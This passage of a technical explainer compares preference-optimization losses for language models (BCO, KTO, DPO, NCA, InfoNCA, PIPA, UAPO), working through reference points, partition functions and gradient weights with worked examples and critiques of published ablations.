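At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a response that is 25% more common among the positives than among the negatives gains a factor of about 9 over a response equally common in both. Small differences in the labels can therefore cause large changes in the model. A larger β makes these changes smaller.

The formula makes it possible to compare BCE with DPO on the same data. Suppose that a prompt has two responses, A and B, that people prefer A in 75% of comparisons, and that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Splitting the comparisons makes A 75% of the positives and 25% of the negatives. With β = 1, to keep the numbers simple, the losses have their minima at different policies:

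| Loss | Probability of A at the minimum |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.75 |
| BCE with δ = 0 | 0.85 |
| BCE with BCO's δ, which settles at −0.51 | 0.90 |

If people prefer A to B with probability 0.75, DPO makes the reward difference equal to the log-odds of that choice, log 3. BCE is minimized at a margin of log 3 for A and −log 3 for B, a difference of 2 log 3, because each comparison counts twice, as a win for one response and a loss for the other. The predicted probability that someone prefers A, σ(r_A − r_B), is then 0.9 instead of 0.75. In this example, BCE with BCO's δ reaches the same policy as DPO with half the β. The doubling comes from splitting comparisons, so it doesn't occur in thumbs-up data collected one response at a time. It complicates experiments that run BCO and DPO on the same pairs with the same β, as Jung and colleagues did with β = 0.1.

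In the row with δ = 0, the density-ratio formula can't be satisfied, because margins of log 3 and −log 3 would give A a probability of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and B one of 0.17. The best valid compromise gives A a probability of 0.85. A reference point of −0.51 lowers the formula's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, and BCO's average settles at that reference point because the example is symmetrical. With several prompts, each generally needs its own offset, which a single δ can't provide.

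When more than two responses are compared, the density ratio for a response is its number of wins divided by its number of losses, regardless of the opponents, so a mediocre response compared only with bad ones gets a high ratio. DPO can account for the opponents' strength because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the comparisons together.

In a real log, nearly every response occurs only once, so its observed ratio is either infinite or zero. The training loss then has no finite minimum, and BCE would keep raising the implicit reward of each positive response towards its ceiling and lowering that of each negative response without limit. What the model learns about new responses depends on how the network generalises from similar text and when the developer stops training. The density ratio describes the target that enough data would define rather than the state of a model after one pass through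 a log.

### Alignment losses as divergence estimates

Putting the best margin back into the BCE loss gives the lowest value that the loss can reach:

log 4 − 2 JS(p₊ ‖ p₋)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences of the two distributions from their equal mixture. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2 when they do not overlap. Haldar and colleagues derive this identity for BCO and propose that alignment losses in general estimate how far apart the desirable and undesirable responses are. If the labels are unrelated to the responses, JS is 0 and the loss can't fall below log 4, or 1.386, its value at the start of training. In the example with A and B, JS is 0.131 and the lowest possible loss is 1.125.

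KTO's loss leads to a different divergence. With equal class weights, the loss is 1 − σ(r − z₀) for a positive example and 1 − σ(z₀ − r) for a negative one, where z₀ is the reference point. Because the loss has no logarithm, its expected value is linear in σ(r − z₀), and the best value of σ(r − z₀) for each response is 1 if the response is more common among the positives and 0 if it is more common among the negatives. The lowest expected loss is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. For A and B, the lowest loss is 0.5.

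The two minima imply different policies. BCO's target distinguishes a response that 55% of users like from one that 95% like, whereas KTO's target would give both an infinite implicit reward. Haldar and colleagues conclude that BCO can capture subtle differences between the distributions that KTO cannot. This conclusion applies in the limit of training, and a KTO model is far from that limit after a short run.

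Both identities also assume that rewards can be adjusted freely. Haldar and colleagues first find the best reward for each response, then add a normalising factor to the policy. A valid policy may be unable to produce those rewards, which in the earlier example required a probability of 1.5 for A. With δ held at zero, the lowest loss a valid policy can reach in that example is 1.159, rather than the ideal 1.125. BCO reaches the ideal only if δ matches the offset that normalisation requires at every prompt.

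They prove only a lower bound for DPO. If all implicit rewards lie between −M and M, the DPO loss is at least −2M times the total variation distance. This bound is never positive, so any positive loss satisfies it. The DPO loss is always positive because it is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the bound gives no information about DPO.

The paper compares DPO with the other methods in a simulation. It takes two normal distributions with the same variance, moves their means apart and calculates the best value of the DPO objective at each distance. This value levels off earlier than the other divergences, which the paper interprets as a sign that DPO is less sensitive once good and bad responses are already far apart.

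They tested the idea by fine-tuning five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to answer safe requests and refuse harmful ones. For each safe request, the positive example was a helpful answer and the negative was a standard refusal. For harmful requests, they reversed the labels. They then measured how often adversarial prompts from the AdvBench benchmark drew an undesired response. BCO's rate was between 0% and 4.7%, lower than DPO's and KTO's on all five models. DPO's rate ranged from 4.6% to 87.7% and was highest on Mistral-7B.

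The ranking of the losses changed with the training data. Training Llama-3.2-1B on pairs in which both responses to a safe request were helpful and one was better gave rates of 8.8% for DPO, 9.8% for BCO and 32.1% for KTO. This partly fits the theory, since DPO was at less of a disadvantage when the two distributions overlapped more. KTO's result does not follow from the theory, because KTO did worse than DPO on this model with both kinds of data. The divergence interpretation is more reliable for describing what BCE estimates than for predicting which loss will work best.

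*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae et al., 2025) applies the ratio view to paired data. It generalises the DPO loss to estimate ratios of the target policy, which identify the policy without a reward model or partition function. BCE instead estimates a ratio between two classes of examples, and recovering a policy from that ratio requires a reference point that may be wrong.

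### Prompts with only negative examples

The density ratio is undefined for a response that appears in neither class, because it is zero divided by zero. The loss has no term for such a response, but the response's probability still changes, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must sum to 1.

Consider a prompt with three possible responses. Users have rated A and B, both negatively, and nobody has rated C. The reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.45 each and C a probability of 0.10. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0, the loss falls as follows:

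| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.386 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.179 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.999 | 0.820 |

All the probability that leaves A and B goes to C, and the loss is the same whether C is an excellent answer or gibberish. The loss also keeps falling long after C has taken nearly all the probability, with 59% of the initial loss remaining when C has a probability of 0.999. The shift can strengthen the downward push on A and B. In the last row, they have implicit rewards of −0.68, and unshifted BCE pushes each down with a weight of 0.34. If δ has fallen to −0.5 along with the other rewards in the dataset, the weight with the shift is 0.46.

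DPO behaves differently if someone has recorded that A, though poor, is better than B. Gradient descent on the three logits raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. By the time A's probability reaches 0.95, C's has dropped to 0.03. A positive example for the same prompt has a similar effect on BCE, because probability removed from the negative examples can move to the positive one.

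*ULMA* warns that overfitting to one negative example may increase the probability of other bad responses. (Its discussion of this point swaps the gradient weights of the positive and negative examples, but the formula in its derivation is correct.) The three-response model reproduces the effect if the reference probabilities are 0.60 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.01 for C. The two negatives, A and B, both start with a weight of 0.5. The first small gradient step on the logits lowers B but raises A, because most of the probability B loses goes to A.

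A language model chooses one token at a time, so the example fits a single token choice better than a whole response. At each position in a negative response, BCE lowers the probability of the token that appears there, and the other tokens gain the probability it loses. The labels do not indicate which of those other tokens would have led to a good answer.

Prompts with only negative responses made up nearly a quarter of the HelpSteer2 conversion. In a log where each prompt occurs once, every prompt with a thumbs-down is of this kind. The model can learn what to write for these prompts only from positive responses to similar prompts, through the weights that all prompts share. If a good answer is known, a developer can add it as a positive, as Lin and colleagues did in Step-KTO.

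## The KTO loss and its reference point

KTO trains on the same labels as BCO and uses the same implicit reward, but its loss levels off as an example becomes more badly misclassified, while BCO's BCE loss keeps rising. KTO also has a different reference point, an estimate of how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues took both features from a theory of how people value gains and losses of money.

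### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to explain why people's choices between gambles do not maximise their expected winnings. In the theory, people judge an outcome z by its distance from a reference point z₀, such as their present wealth. The 1992 version gives the outcome this value:

- v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for a gain
- v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α for a loss

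The median participant in their experiments had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these parameters, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a gain of $200 a value of about 106, less than twice as much (diminishing sensitivity). A loss of $100 has a value of about −129, more than twice the magnitude of the value of a $100 gain (loss aversion).

The exponent α made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function σ. This keeps the reference point and strengthens the diminishing sensitivity, because σ levels off while the original function grows forever. Loss aversion mostly disappears, because the class weights λ_D and λ_U that replace λ are both 1 by default and depend on the example's label, not on whether its reward is above or below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly don't value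 text the way they value money, so prospect theory explains where the loss came from but is little evidence that it works.

### The loss and the exact reference point

The full loss is

L_KTO = E[λ_y − v(x,y)]

where λ_y is the class weight for the example's label, and

- v(x,y) = λ_D σ(r(x,y) − z₀) for a positive example
- v(x,y) = λ_U σ(z₀ − r(x,y)) for a negative example
- z₀ = β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

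If a positive example has an implicit reward of 0.3 and z₀ is 0.1, the margin is 0.2, the value is 0.55 and the loss is 0.45. Ethayarajh and colleagues write the log-ratio and the KL divergence without β and multiply the difference between them by β inside the sigmoid, which is equivalent. In their formula for KTO, Jung and colleagues include β in the reward but omit it from the reference point. At β = 0.1, a program that copied their formula would subtract a reference point ten times too large.

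The exact z₀ is the average implicit reward of the responses that the trained model itself writes to the prompt. This matters because of the partition function. At the optimum, every response to a prompt has the implicit reward R(x,y) − β log Z(x), so the average contains the same β log Z(x), and subtracting it leaves

r(x,y) − z₀ = R(x,y) − (average R of the model's own responses to x)

So an exact z₀ would do for a single response what the second response does in DPO. In the earlier example of a decent response with a true reward of 0.2, the margin would be 0.11 at the hard prompt and −0.10 at the easy one. These signs match the optimal policy, which raises the response's probability at the hard prompt and lowers it at the easy one.

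A prompt with two possible answers, one good and one bad, shows how z₀ changes as the model learns. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and β = 1. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) derives a margin of (1 − p) log[p/(1 − p)] for an answer with probability p.

| Probability of the good answer | z₀ | Margin of the good answer | Margin of the bad answer |
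|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.22 | −1.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.05 | −4.55 |

The good answer's margin peaks at 0.28 and then shrinks, because the model writes this answer so often that the average reward approaches the answer's own reward. The bad answer's margin keeps falling. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that if the model raises the reward of a good example bluntly, the KL term rises too and "no progress is made", so the model has to learn exactly what makes the example good.

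That is true of the loss value but not of the updates. For stability, KTO treats z₀ as a constant when computing the gradient, so the model gets no direct penalty for raising z₀. As in BCE, the label alone determines whether an update raises or lowers an example's log-probability, and the reference point affects only the size of the update.

### Estimating z₀ from mismatched pairs

Computing z₀ exactly would mean sampling responses from the trained model throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the responses in the current microbatch, the group of examples that the hardware processes together. It pairs each prompt with the next example's response, and the last prompt with the first response. With the three rows of the invented log, the poem request gets the code patch, the build request gets the tax explanation and the tax question gets the poem. The estimate is

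ẑ₀ = β max(0, average of log[π_θ(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] over the mismatched pairs)

If the three log-ratios are 2, −1 and 0.5, their average is 0.5, and at β = 0.1 the estimate is 0.05. If the first is −2 instead, the average is −0.83 and the clamp sets the estimate to zero. Every example in the microbatch uses the same estimate. The procedure needs at least two examples and an extra forward pass. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose mismatched pairs because people often pick the responses in a dataset for being especially good or bad, so the responses' rewards on their own prompts are unusually high or low.

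This estimate differs greatly from the definition because the responses come from the dataset rather than the trained model, and they are paired with prompts they weren't written for. For responses from any distribution q, the average log-ratio is KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π_θ), which is negative whenever the trained model fits those responses worse than the reference model does. We have no particular reason to expect that training a model to answer requests will make a code patch more likely after a request for a poem, so negative averages should be common.

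The clamp replaces negative averages with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the variance of the estimate but biases it upwards. For example, raw averages of 0.5 and −0.5 have a mean of 0 before clamping and 0.25 after. They also point out that a model can learn to avoid certain bad responses whatever the prompt, which lowers the mismatched log-ratios and can make ẑ₀ too small.

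A shared ẑ₀ also keeps the partition functions from cancelling, because one number cannot match the different partition functions of all the prompts in a microbatch. In practice, KTO therefore has the same problem as BCO, which uses a single running average.

Ethayarajh and colleagues expect ẑ₀ to fall quickly to about zero if the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the positive examples. In that case, they suggest setting it to zero and skipping the forward pass. They consider the estimate necessary if the reference model had no supervised fine-tuning or was fine-tuned on other data.

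### Examples that look badly misclassified

For a positive example with margin u, the KTO gradient is −λ_D β σ(u)σ(−u) ∇log π_θ(y|x). The BCE gradient has σ(−u) in place of the product:

| Margin u | BCE weight, σ(−u) | KTO weight, σ(u)σ(−u) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The two weights are nearly equal at a margin of 4, but at −4, where the classifier is confidently wrong, BCE's weight is about 55 times KTO's. For a negative example, the BCE column is reversed and the KTO column stays the same. At β = 0.1, a margin of −4 means the unscaled log-ratio is 40 below the reference point. On a 300-token response, that takes an average drop of only 0.13 per token, so long responses can reach it much more easily than short ones.

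Suppose a user gives a wrong answer a thumbs-up by accident. As other examples teach the model to avoid such answers, its implicit reward falls. Under KTO, the example's influence on training then shrinks, while under BCE it would grow. But the same can happen to a correct proof in unusual notation. If it shares much of its wording with wrong proofs, training on those lowers its reward, and KTO's upward push weakens even though the model still needs to learn from the proof. KTO treats the two cases alike because its loss depends only on the margin and the label.

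Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may underfit for this reason, and suggest a lower β and more epochs. When the log-ratio is 40 below the reference point, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the weight from 0.018 to 0.105. The gradient roughly triples, because it also contains a factor of β, which is halved.

KTO does not protect against bad labels at the start of training, because every margin is then zero and a mislabelled example gets the same weight of 0.25 as any other. It starts to reduce that weight only if the rest of the data pushes the example's reward in the direction opposite to its label, which requires enough similar examples with correct labels.

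The KTO paper also includes a theorem about contradictory feedback. Suppose people prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons, and a developer splits each comparison into a desirable label for the preferred output and an undesirable label for the other. With equal class weights, every KTO update raises the odds of A over B. DPO's optimum can still leave B more likely. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which is not enough if that model made B 100 times as likely as A.

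The theorem compares DPO's optimum with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO also raises A's odds at every step until it reaches its optimum. KTO never reaches such a point, because its target reward for the majority's answer is infinite. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favoring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### The ablations in the KTO paper

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained variants of KTO for one epoch on UltraFeedback to see which parts of the loss mattered. All variants started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already supervised fine-tuned on a different dataset. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, BBH contains hard reasoning tasks, TydiQA tests question answering in several languages, and AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare chat responses with a baseline's.

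| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| Reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| Log-sigmoid in place of sigmoid | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| Linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

Replacing the sigmoid with the log-sigmoid turns KTO into BCE with KTO's reference point. This change removed most of the gain on GSM8K and left the BBH score below the starting model's. Fixing the reference point at zero did less harm. The linear version, in which no example ever loses weight, reduced the BBH score to almost nothing. On TydiQA, however, KTO fell 5 points below the starting model and the log-sigmoid variant did not.

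The GSM8K figures are probably less precise than they look. All are multiples of 0.5, as they would be if the test had used 200 problems. On a test of that size, the 4-point drop from removing z₀ amounts to eight problems and could easily be due to chance, while the 11-point drop from using the log-sigmoid is about twice the sampling error. The experiments also used DPO's default learning rate for every method, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the learning rate affected performance more than any other setting. Tuning it separately for each variant could change the gaps.

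Another variant saves memory by dropping the reference model and assuming that model would give every response the same probability. The margin before scaling by β is then the response's log-probability plus the entropy of the trained model's responses. (The paper prints a minus sign before the entropy, but the definition of z₀ gives a plus.) With λ_D raised to 1.75, this variant scored 47.5 on GSM8K and 51.6 on BBH, so its scores on these two tests fell less than the log-sigmoid variant's did.

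### Whether the clamp holds the model back

Jung and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the design. They object to the sigmoid because it shrinks the gradients of misclassified examples, and they recommend BCO to anyone who wants to "treat all data samples equitably". *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) likewise says that BCO preserves informative gradients across samples. But "equitably" is a poor description of weights that run from 0.018 to 0.982, and a large weight on misclassified examples is useful only if their labels are right.

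Their second objection, in the 2025 version of the paper, is to the clamp, which keeps the reference point at or above zero. Positive examples push rewards above the reference point and negative examples push them below it, so the average reward should stay near that point. But the average reward over the reference model's responses must fall below zero for the model to change, so the clamp holds the model too close to the reference model.

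This argument treats two different averages as one. KTO's z₀ is the average reward over the trained model's responses, which equals β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) and can never be negative. In the two-answer example, when the good answer has a probability of 0.9, the average reward is 0.37 over the trained model's responses and −0.51 over the reference model's. A negative estimate of z₀ is therefore an error, and the clamp removes it. Part of the objection remains, because a value that is never negative may be a poor one to subtract from the rewards of responses in a dataset, whose average can be well below zero.

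That objection has some force. In the earlier pair with rewards of −1 and −3, moving the reference point changes the balance between the two pushes:

| Loss and reference point | Upward weight on the preferred response | Downward weight on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| BCE, 0 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| KTO, 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| KTO's sigmoid, −2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the reference point at zero, the upward push is stronger under both losses and brings the average back towards zero, as Jung and colleagues say. But under KTO, this push weakens as the rewards fall further. At rewards of −4 and −6, the upward weight is 0.98 under BCE and 0.018 under KTO. The anchoring argument is therefore stronger against unshifted BCE than against KTO.

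In their training runs, ẑ₀ fell to zero early and stayed there. KTO's estimated KL divergence levelled off about as low as that of unshifted BCE, well below that of BCO and DPO. Models trained with KTO and unshifted BCE also gave shorter responses. On Capybara, a dataset of conversations, Llama-3.2-3B's responses averaged 323 tokens after KTO and 324 after unshifted BCE, compared with 387 after DPO and 417 after BCO.

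These results do not show that the clamp was responsible. The models had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which is when Ethayarajh and colleagues expect ẑ₀ to vanish. A plot of clamped values also looks the same whether the raw average was just below zero, where the clamp hardly matters, or far below it.

The KL estimate also does not show directly that KTO stayed close to the reference model, because it is an average over the training responses. It would be zero if KTO had raised every preferred response to a reward of 3 and lowered every rejected one to −3, even though at β = 0.1 each preferred response would be e³⁰ times as likely as before. A low value means the rewards were balanced around zero, which a reference point of zero tends to produce.

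The learning rate is another possible cause. On UltraFeedback and Capybara, Jung and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every method, a tenth of the rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. Small steps keep a model near its starting point with any loss. Running KTO without the clamp at a suitable learning rate would be a much more direct test.

The two papers also tried different combinations of loss shape and reference point:

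| | Reference point 0 | KTO's ẑ₀ | BCO's running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Both | Neither |
| Log-sigmoid | Jung and colleagues | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Jung and colleagues |

Both papers found some benefit from a reference point that moves during training, but their results differ on how much the shape of the loss matters. The log-sigmoid did much worse than the sigmoid in the 2024 ablation, but KTO and unshifted BCE performed similarly in the BCO experiments, where ẑ₀ had collapsed and shape was almost the only difference between the two losses.

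Part of the explanation may be that the KTO ablation relied mainly on benchmarks with known answers, while the BCO comparison used GPT-4o's judgements of chat responses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the log-sigmoid also cut the AlpacaEval score in the ablation from 12.5% to 7.4%. The base models, earlier fine-tuning and learning rates also differed. Neither paper combined the sigmoid with BCO's running average, so the papers don't show whether BCO's advantage over KTO depends on the log-sigmoid.

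### Learning the reference point

Two methods from 2025 let the model learn a separate reference point for each prompt. Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, start from the probability that a response is positive. They treat the trained model as the distribution of positive responses and the reference model as the distribution of negative ones. Bayes' rule then gives

p(positive | x,y) = σ( log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − log[p(negative | x)/p(positive | x)] )

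With β = 1, the first term is the implicit reward, and the second corresponds to KTO's reference point. The second term should be log 3, or 1.10, for a prompt where three quarters of the responses are bad, and −1.10 where three quarters are good. KTO instead uses the KL divergence, which starts at zero and is never negative. In effect, it assumes that half the responses to every prompt are bad when training starts, and that the bad share grows as the model moves away from the reference model. Wang, Li and Liu reasonably call this assumption heuristic.

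Their derivation is a better reason to allow negative reference points than the anchoring argument. But it depends on the reference model's outputs resembling the negative examples. That is doubtful when the model has just had supervised fine-tuning on good answers, as it had in their experiments.

One version of their method, PIPA-N, adds a small network that estimates p(positive | x) and trains it together with the language model. They compared it with KTO on solutions to mathematics problems, using unpaired data with one correctness label per solution:

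| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, KTO | 76.0 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, PIPA-N | 81.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, KTO | 64.4 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PIPA-N | 74.2 | 52.0 |

These are sizeable gains, and the researchers searched over learning rates for each method. But PIPA-N also replaces the sigmoid with the log-sigmoid and applies the loss to each token instead of the whole response, so the gains may not come from the learned reference point. In a separate test, fixing the small network's output at 0.5 lowered GSM8K from 78.2 to 73.5 and MATH from 51.8 to 47.9. The baseline scores in that test are for PIPA-M, a related method that treats the reference model as the distribution of all responses, good and bad, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the reference point in PIPA-N either.

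Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, propose UAPO, in which a linear layer computes a reference point a(x) from the prompt. For a preferred and a rejected response, the loss is

−log σ(r_w − a(x)) − log σ(a(x) − r_l)

UAPO's loss is binary cross-entropy with a learned shift. Unlike KTO, UAPO backpropagates through the reference point. The aim is to learn the midpoint for each prompt, which BCO approximates with a single average.

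Wang, Jia and colleagues use two prompts to show that a constant reference point would fail in a trained model. For one prompt, the learned reference point is −10.8. For the other, the preferred response has a reward of −11.3, so a classifier that used −10.8 everywhere would classify it as negative. The example exaggerates the problem for KTO and BCO because it comes from a variant of UAPO that has no reference model. That variant uses the response's average log-probability per token as the reward, which varies a great deal between prompts even before training.

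On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for response length, UAPO beat KTO 41.2% to 34.1% on Llama-3-8B and 70.2% to 61.7% on Gemma-2-9B, but lost 23.1% to 24.5% on Mistral-7B. All these runs used paired data. Like PIPA-N, UAPO changes both the loss shape and the reference point.

Neither method has been tested on a log in which each prompt occurs only once, and a learned reference point could fail there. If a prompt has one positive response, the easiest way to reduce the loss may be to lower the reference point for that prompt without changing the response's probability. If the reference point drops to −4 while the implicit reward is still zero, the margin is 4 and the response gets a weight of only 0.018. The layer that computes the reference point would then have learned which prompts get a thumbs-up, while the language model would have learned very little about how to answer them.

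## Losses that keep the numeric score

BCO and KTO use a score only to choose a label, so responses scored 4 and 3 get either opposite labels or the same label. Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) converts the score into the probability that a response came from the ideal policy, but it needs several scored responses per prompt. Other losses accept a single scored response per prompt, and each must handle the partition function Z(x) in its own way.

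### Guessing which model wrote a response

NCA adapts noise contrastive estimation, which fits a distribution by training a classifier to tell its samples from noise. Here the distribution is the optimal policy π*, and the noise samples come from the reference model.

Chen and colleagues use two constants where the earlier formulas had only β. Their optimal policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/α) / Z(x)

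where Z(x) is now the average of exp(R/α) over the reference model's responses. The temperature α sets how much a difference in score matters, and β only scales the implicit reward.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and samples a response from π* or from π_ref, depending on the result. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given response came from π* is

π*(y|x) / [π*(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)] = e^(R/α) / [Z(x) + e^(R/α)] = σ(R/α − log Z(x))

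Putting the trained model in place of π* gives the classifier's prediction, σ(log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]). When β is 1, this is simply σ(r(x,y)). Training the classifier with BCE then means minimising

−E over π* of log σ(r) − E over π_ref of log σ(−r)

Nobody can sample from π*. But π* is the reference model with each response reweighted by e^(R/α)/Z(x), so a weighted average over the reference model's responses gives the same result. If a prompt has K scored responses, the mean of their e^(R/α) values serves as an estimate of Z(x), and the loss for the prompt becomes

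L_NCA = −Σ_i [ w_i log σ(r_i) + (1/K) log σ(−r_i) ], with w_i = e^(R_i/α) / Σ_j e^(R_j/α)

Every response appears twice in this loss, as a positive example with the softmax weight w_i and as a negative example with the weight 1/K. The negative term is a regulariser that holds the implicit reward down. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the loss reaches its minimum at r(x,y) = R(x,y)/α − log Z(x), which makes the trained model equal to π*. For a finite set of K responses, setting the derivative to zero gives the target r_i = log(K w_i).

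### Four responses scored 1 to 4

Suppose one prompt has four responses that score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every implicit reward is zero at the start of training, so the negative gradient of the loss with respect to each response's log-probability is proportional to w_i − 1/4.

| Score | Weight, α = 1 | Weight minus 1/4 | Target reward | Weight, α = 3 | Weight minus 1/4 | Target reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
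| 1 | 0.032 | −0.218 | −2.05 | 0.142 | −0.108 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 0.087 | −0.163 | −1.05 | 0.198 | −0.052 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.237 | −0.013 | −0.05 | 0.276 | +0.026 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.644 | +0.394 | +0.95 | 0.385 | +0.135 | +0.43 |

With α = 1, the first update raises only the response that scored 4. The response that scored 3 is above the average score of 2.5, but the 4 gets so much of the weight that the 3 gets just under 1/4. With α = 3, the first update raises both. In each case, a one-point increase in score raises the target reward by exactly 1/α.

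The right α therefore depends on the units of the scores. Chen and colleagues used a default α of 0.01 to train on UltraFeedback, where scores run from 0 to 10. If the scores enter the formula on that scale, a gap of one point multiplies the weight by e¹⁰⁰, so the best response gets practically all the weight and the other scores hardly matter. They tried values of α up to 3.33 and found that performance depended less on α than on β.

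Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves NCA's weights unchanged. This removes the effect of a rater's leniency if one person scored every response to the prompt. But NCA, like a per-prompt threshold, therefore ignores the absolute level of the scores. If four poor answers score 1, 1, 1 and 2, the first update with α = 1 raises the probability of the answer that scored 2.

The derivation also assumes that the K responses came from the reference model, but UltraFeedback's came from a variety of models. If these models write better answers than the reference model, the estimate of Z(x) is too high and all the target rewards are too low.

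### InfoNCA and the route back to DPO

InfoNCA, from the same paper, changes the guessing game. Of K responses, one now comes from π* and the others from the reference model, and the classifier has to pick out the one from π*. The probability that it is response i is

e^(R_i/α) / Σ_j e^(R_j/α)

which is the softmax weight w_i again. Z(x) has dropped out because it divides every term equally. The loss is the cross-entropy of a K-class classifier:

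L_InfoNCA = −Σ_i w_i log[ e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j) ]

With two responses of unequal score, letting α go to 0 moves all the weight to the better one, and the loss becomes −log σ(r_w − r_l), the DPO loss. DPO is thus the special case of InfoNCA with two responses and no information about the size of the gap. (Chen and colleagues write that the InfoNCA loss reaches zero at its optimum. Its minimum is actually the entropy of the weights, which is 0.95 in the example with α = 1, so a training loss that levels off there need not signal a problem.)

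InfoNCA's loss is minimized when r(x,y) = R(x,y)/α + C(x), where C(x) can be any function of the prompt. Adding the same amount to every implicit reward for a prompt does not change the loss, so InfoNCA controls only how likely the responses are relative to one another. NCA does not allow an arbitrary C(x), because it compares each response with the reference model separately.

For a pair with α close to 0, the NCA loss is

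−log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l)

If the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses are 1 and −1, NCA's loss is 1.13. If both rewards fall by 2, to −1 and −3, NCA's loss rises to 1.49, while DPO's stays at 0.127. NCA's loss resembles unshifted BCE, but it puts half the weight on the rejected response and adds a term that penalizes high rewards for the preferred one. The added term gives the preferred response's reward a finite target of log 2, or about 0.69. In 2024 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the probability of preferred responses rose under NCA and fell under DPO, which they suspect explains NCA's better results on mathematics and code.

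### Why NCA cannot use a single response

With one response per prompt (K = 1), the softmax weight and 1/K both equal 1, whatever the score. The NCA loss is then −log σ(r) − log σ(−r), which has its minimum at r = 0. Training with NCA on a log of single responses would therefore keep the model where it started, whether the responses scored 1 or 5. InfoNCA would provide no training signal, because the loss of a one-class classifier is always zero.

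A few responses give only a rough estimate of Z(x). Because no weight exceeds 1, the target reward for K responses can't exceed log K. With four responses and β = 1, NCA's target therefore makes the best one at most four times as likely as under the reference model. If only one in a thousand of the reference model's responses were that good, the true optimal policy could make it up to a thousand times as likely.

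NCA therefore suits datasets such as UltraFeedback, which has four scored responses per prompt. A developer whose log has only one user-rated response per prompt could sample more from the reference model, but a person or an automatic scorer would then have to rate them on the users' scale.

### Self-normalisation when β is not 1

The proof that NCA recovers π* relies on the constraint that π_θ/π_ref averages to 1 over the reference model's responses, which Chen and colleagues call self-normalisation. The target e^(R/α)/Z(x) also satisfies this constraint, so a valid model can reach the target when β is 1. However, their code multiplies the log-ratio by β, which defaults to 0.01 in the runs on scored data and 0.1 in the runs on preference pairs.

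With any other β, the target reward implies

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) [e^(R/α)/Z(x)]^(1/β)

For β below 1, these values add up to more than 1 unless every response has the same score (by Jensen's inequality). Suppose the four responses in the example are the only possible ones and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.25. With α = 1 and β = 1, the formula gives the softmax weights, which are valid probabilities. With β = 0.5, the values add up to 1.9, and with β = 0.1, the formula gives the best response alone a "probability" of about 3,200.

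No model can do that, so training produces a compromise. Minimising the loss over valid probabilities at β = 0.1 gives the 4 a probability of 0.94 and the 3 a probability of 0.06, with almost nothing left for the other two. The policy that α = 1 was supposed to produce gives 0.64 to the 4 and 0.24 to the 3.

InfoNCA works better than NCA with a small β because its free term C(x) absorbs the normalisation. The result is a valid policy proportional to π_ref exp(R/(αβ)), so α and β act together as one temperature. NCA was designed to avoid reference points, but with the usual values of β it would need one for each prompt to do the same. In the example at β = 0.1, that reference point is −0.81.

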